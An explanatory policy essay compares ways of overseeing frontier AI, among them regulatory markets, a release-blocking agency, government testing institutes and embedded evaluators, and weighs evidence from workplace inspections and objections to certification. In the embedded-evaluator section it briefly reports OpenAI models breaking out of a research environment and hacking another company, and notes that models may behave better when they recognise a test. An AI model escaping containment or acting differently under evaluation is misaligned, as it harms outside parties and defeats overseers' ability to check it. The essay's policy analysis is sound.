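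That answer works only if the government can measure the outcomes. The government could catch a lenient regulator of triage assistants within months by comparing the assistants' suggestions with patients' diagnoses. Leniency is much harder to detect when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 10% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would have a 59% chance of a clean record, compared with 77% for the strict one. The government would learn little from either record, and would have to inspect the regulators' work instead.

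How the government pays regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a mathematical model of private regulators, AI companies and a government that sets the regulators' incentives. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave just well enough for the amount of checking they face, and regulators lose their reason to develop better checks. In the model, it works better to reward regulators by default and withhold the reward when they miss something they should have caught. But somebody has to discover what they missed, which again requires repeat checks. The model also assumes that the government can force every company to use a regulator.

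Fathom's case for IVOs, the private assessors that California will designate, comes from this idea. Fathom argues that legislatures move too slowly to write technical rules for AI and that developers should not judge their own safety. It therefore wants the state to approve private experts, who can change their tests as the technology changes. But California's law leaves out two parts of Hadfield and Clark's design, the required outcomes and the duty to hire a regulator.

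When participation is voluntary, strict regulators have to compete with the option of having no regulator. Ball, whose scheme is also voluntary, accepts this competition and relies on legal protection to attract developers. He also sees a problem with staffing, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. He suggests requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry.

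### An agency that can block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on the FAA, which must certify a new type of plane before an airline can fly passengers in it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of computing power, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

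The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI research done by AI, which could make the other three risks grow faster. Amodei previously preferred to make developers publish their safety procedures, because nobody knew exactly which risks would appear or how to test for them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

Amodei's proposal is more compatible with regulatory markets than the comparison with the FAA suggests. He would accept either a government agency or private organisations as testers, as long as the government authorised and inspected the private ones. In both cases, the government could block a release. Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal of the same month could not block one.

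The power to block a release matters most for harms that no fine or compensation could repair. If an agency had that power and the law defined failure precisely, companies would also know in advance what happens when a model fails a test. Aviation officials can base their definitions of failure on decades of crash investigations. AI officials have no such record, and two teams could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives too much help to someone making a biological weapon. An agency with every power it needs can also still miss a danger when the company does most of the checking, as happened with the 737 MAX.

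David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers carried on without such limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would be easy for Anthropic to follow but not for its competitors.

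Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its detailed proposals, supports him. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The software firm behind the triage assistant would be exempt, but the rules would apply to a fast-growing competitor of Anthropic that had just crossed the threshold and would probably have fewer lawyers and safety staff.

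Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He also notes that some of China's rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than America's. Neither point solves the problem of queues. A restaurant can open a few weeks late without losing much, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. A legal deadline for the agency's decision would help, although an agency short of testers might meet it by testing less.

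An agency could also misuse its power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. No developer could have planned for the order, whatever its merits. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to his four risks, with protection against political favouritism. A court that could quickly review the agency's evidence would make that protection more credible.

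### Government testing institutes

Governments can test models without regulating them. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Developers give the institutes access voluntarily, often before release. For example, OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors, including both institutes, early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. Testing an early version can reveal a problem while the developer still has time to fix it.

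Government testers have two advantages over private certifiers. They can consult officials who know secret details about weapons and cyberattacks, which no private certifier could safely publish in a test. Taxpayers also fund them, so they do not lose income when a developer dislikes their findings.

But when cooperation is voluntary, a developer has some control over the institute. The developer can allow less time for testing, withhold a model or stop cooperating, and the institute cannot fine it or delay the release. The institute may therefore hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test. Governments can also change an institute's priorities, as the American government did in 2025 when it renamed its institute and shifted the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

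Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a biological weapon might help someone build one. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves much of the choice to OpenAI. The institutes also do not issue certificates, and the British one said when it began that it did not aim to declare any system safe. A hospital that required government testing in a contract would therefore not know what assurance it was getting.

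Some of this secrecy may become unnecessary. In 2026 AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, without access to the model's parameters. The two sides relied on hardware that can prove which software it is running (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The method protects both the test and the model, but AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process.

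### What workplace inspections show

The best evidence on public inspection comes from workplace safety in California. From 1996 to 2006 the state's inspectors, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Random selection avoids a common problem in judging inspectors. They usually visit after an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so they can get credit for an improvement they did not cause.

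*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the inspectors had not chosen. All had a single site and at least ten employees.

| Outcome | Inspected firms compared with similar firms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 9.4% fewer | 2.1% to 17.7% fewer |
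| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8.3% to 51.3% lower |

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after a visit. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) added that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years. About 4.4% of the inspected firms went out of business during the study, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or credit ratings either.

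The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random choices, so they had to find similar firms for comparison themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study therefore gives a moderate rating to the evidence that inspections caused the decline.

The same team later studied federal inspections using a true lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the trial covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (P=0.07). The trial again found no significant effect on business. The true benefit of public inspection may therefore be well below 9%, but each inspection cost the federal agency only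 about $3,400, so even a small benefit could be worth the money.

The two studies show that officials whom the employer neither chose nor paid can reduce injuries without visibly damaging firms. This is evidence against the claim that public inspection must cripple an industry, but neither study compared public inspectors with private ones. The inspectors also knew what to look for, such as a saw without a guard, and could order the employer to fix it. An AI agency could have the same legal power without knowing what to look for.

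### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but sits inside the AI company, with access similar to a senior employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for using them. Apollo is a non-government organisation that tests models for deception, so it stands to gain work from the idea.

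Testing only the finished model can miss some risks. A model can do damage inside the company developing it long before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent that. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

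In September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed the idea, researchers and evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people had signed it by October, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

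- **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and do not pay them according to their findings.
- **Variety.** Several organisations with different expertise work in each company and can publish their disagreements.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
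- **Protection.** The company cannot punish evaluators for an unwelcome finding, whether by suing them or by ending their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see the same systems, data and offices as the company's own senior risk assessors, and can talk to staff in private.

The trial OpenAI began with four organisations in November 2026 falls short of some of these conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

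Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

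Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the trial is worthwhile and the four organisations are credible, but he does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. He compares the work of one of them, Goodfire, to a contractor's, because its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. An organisation can do useful safety work on those terms, but a hospital or regulator should not treat it as an independent certifier.

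Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are independent even when no AI company owns them. He argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share staff, board members and donors, and have close ties to the industry. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with the risk of an AI catastrophe. Teams with the same training and donors may overlook the same things. However, shared backgrounds don't prove that anyone has softened a finding, and these evaluators have published reports that alarmed the public.

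Bak-Coleman also notes that the idea borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant's owner cannot choose them, narrow their task or end their stay after six weeks. Governments could give embedded evaluators similar rights. According to Johnson, California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should require companies that develop the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators, with recommendations due in November 2026.

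### Dividing the work

The four approaches have different strengths, and none is best on every count.

| | Regulatory market | Agency that can block releases | Government testing institute | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can match industry salaries | Must hire from the industry or license private testers | Strong where state secrets matter | Specialists who see daily work |
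| Speed | Regulators can change their methods quickly | Queues are possible | Quick when the developer cooperates | Can find problems during training |
| Access to secrets | Whatever the licence rules require | Whatever the law requires | Whatever the developer allows | Potentially the deepest, but narrow in OpenAI's trial |
| Independence | Weak if clients choose their regulator | Free of clients, but exposed to politicians | Free of clients, but exposed to politicians | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
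| Power to compel | Comes from the state's licensing rules | Strong | None | None without a law |
| Cost to small firms | Fees, which competition may lower | Low if the law exempts them | Low, since taxpayers pay | High, so suited to the largest developers |

The state's main advantage is power, while private organisations find it easier to hire experts. A public body could therefore set the required outcomes, give testers a legal right of access, and choose which team examines which developer. Private teams would do most of the tests. A government institute would handle those that involve state secrets and repeat a sample of the rest. The decision to block a model should stay with officials who answer to a legislature and the courts, because a private firm should not be able to block another firm's product on its own authority.

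Evaluators embedded in the company make sense for a handful of frontier developers, where dangers may appear during training. They would be too expensive for a software firm that makes a medical triage assistant. A private certifier with medical experience could test that firm's product under a health regulator's supervision, much as notified bodies do for medical devices in Europe.

Under this division, the state still needs some experts of its own. An official who cannot understand a test report will tend to approve whatever the testers recommend, which would leave the decision to the private teams.

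### Objections to certifying AI at all

The California Chamber of Commerce and several trade groups object that standards for assessing AI are too immature to support a certification system. Their objection has merit, since evaluators of frontier models still lack shared technical standards, and the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI partly because the accompanying standards were late. A premature standard might also entrench a poor test or make small firms pay for certificates that prove little.

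Standards often mature because people have started inspecting. Hartford's inspectors examined boilers for nearly fifty years before the first full boiler code, which the company contributed to. If nobody assesses AI until the standards are ready, the people writing them will have little experience to draw on. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's law on IVOs, has urged countries and leading AI companies to set up standards committees, partly so that evaluators can do their jobs properly.

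The immaturity of AI standards is a better argument against giving certificates strong legal effects than against requiring tests. A state could make developers publish independent results now and wait for better standards before letting courts decide lawsuits on the basis of a certificate. It could also move faster where good tests already exist, as they do for triage assistants.

Some civil-society groups worry about the opposite, that assessment will shield companies from stricter rules and from the people they harm. Legislators can remove the most direct shield by refusing to give certified firms protection in court, as California eventually did. They can do less about the public relations value of an assessment. OpenAI presents its trial as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the access is much narrower than Altman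 promised. Pointing to outside assessors may help a company persuade legislators that nothing more is needed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls embedding a complement to other oversight, not a replacement.

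Critics also fear that assessors will focus on catastrophes and miss everyday harms. Amodei's four risks would not cover the man whose heart attack the triage assistant missed, or an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software. Supporters can reply that a certification scheme can choose to cover everyday harms too. Hadfield and Clark's examples of outcomes include fair hiring and fewer accidents with driverless cars, and the forum's letter asks evaluators to investigate significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the models.

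The reply is fair, but somebody has to put each harm on the list. Developers, evaluators and officials will usually take part when a government chooses its outcomes, but patients usually won't. If nobody speaks for patients, the government may set a target for the assistant's average accuracy but none for its accuracy on heart attacks without chest pain.
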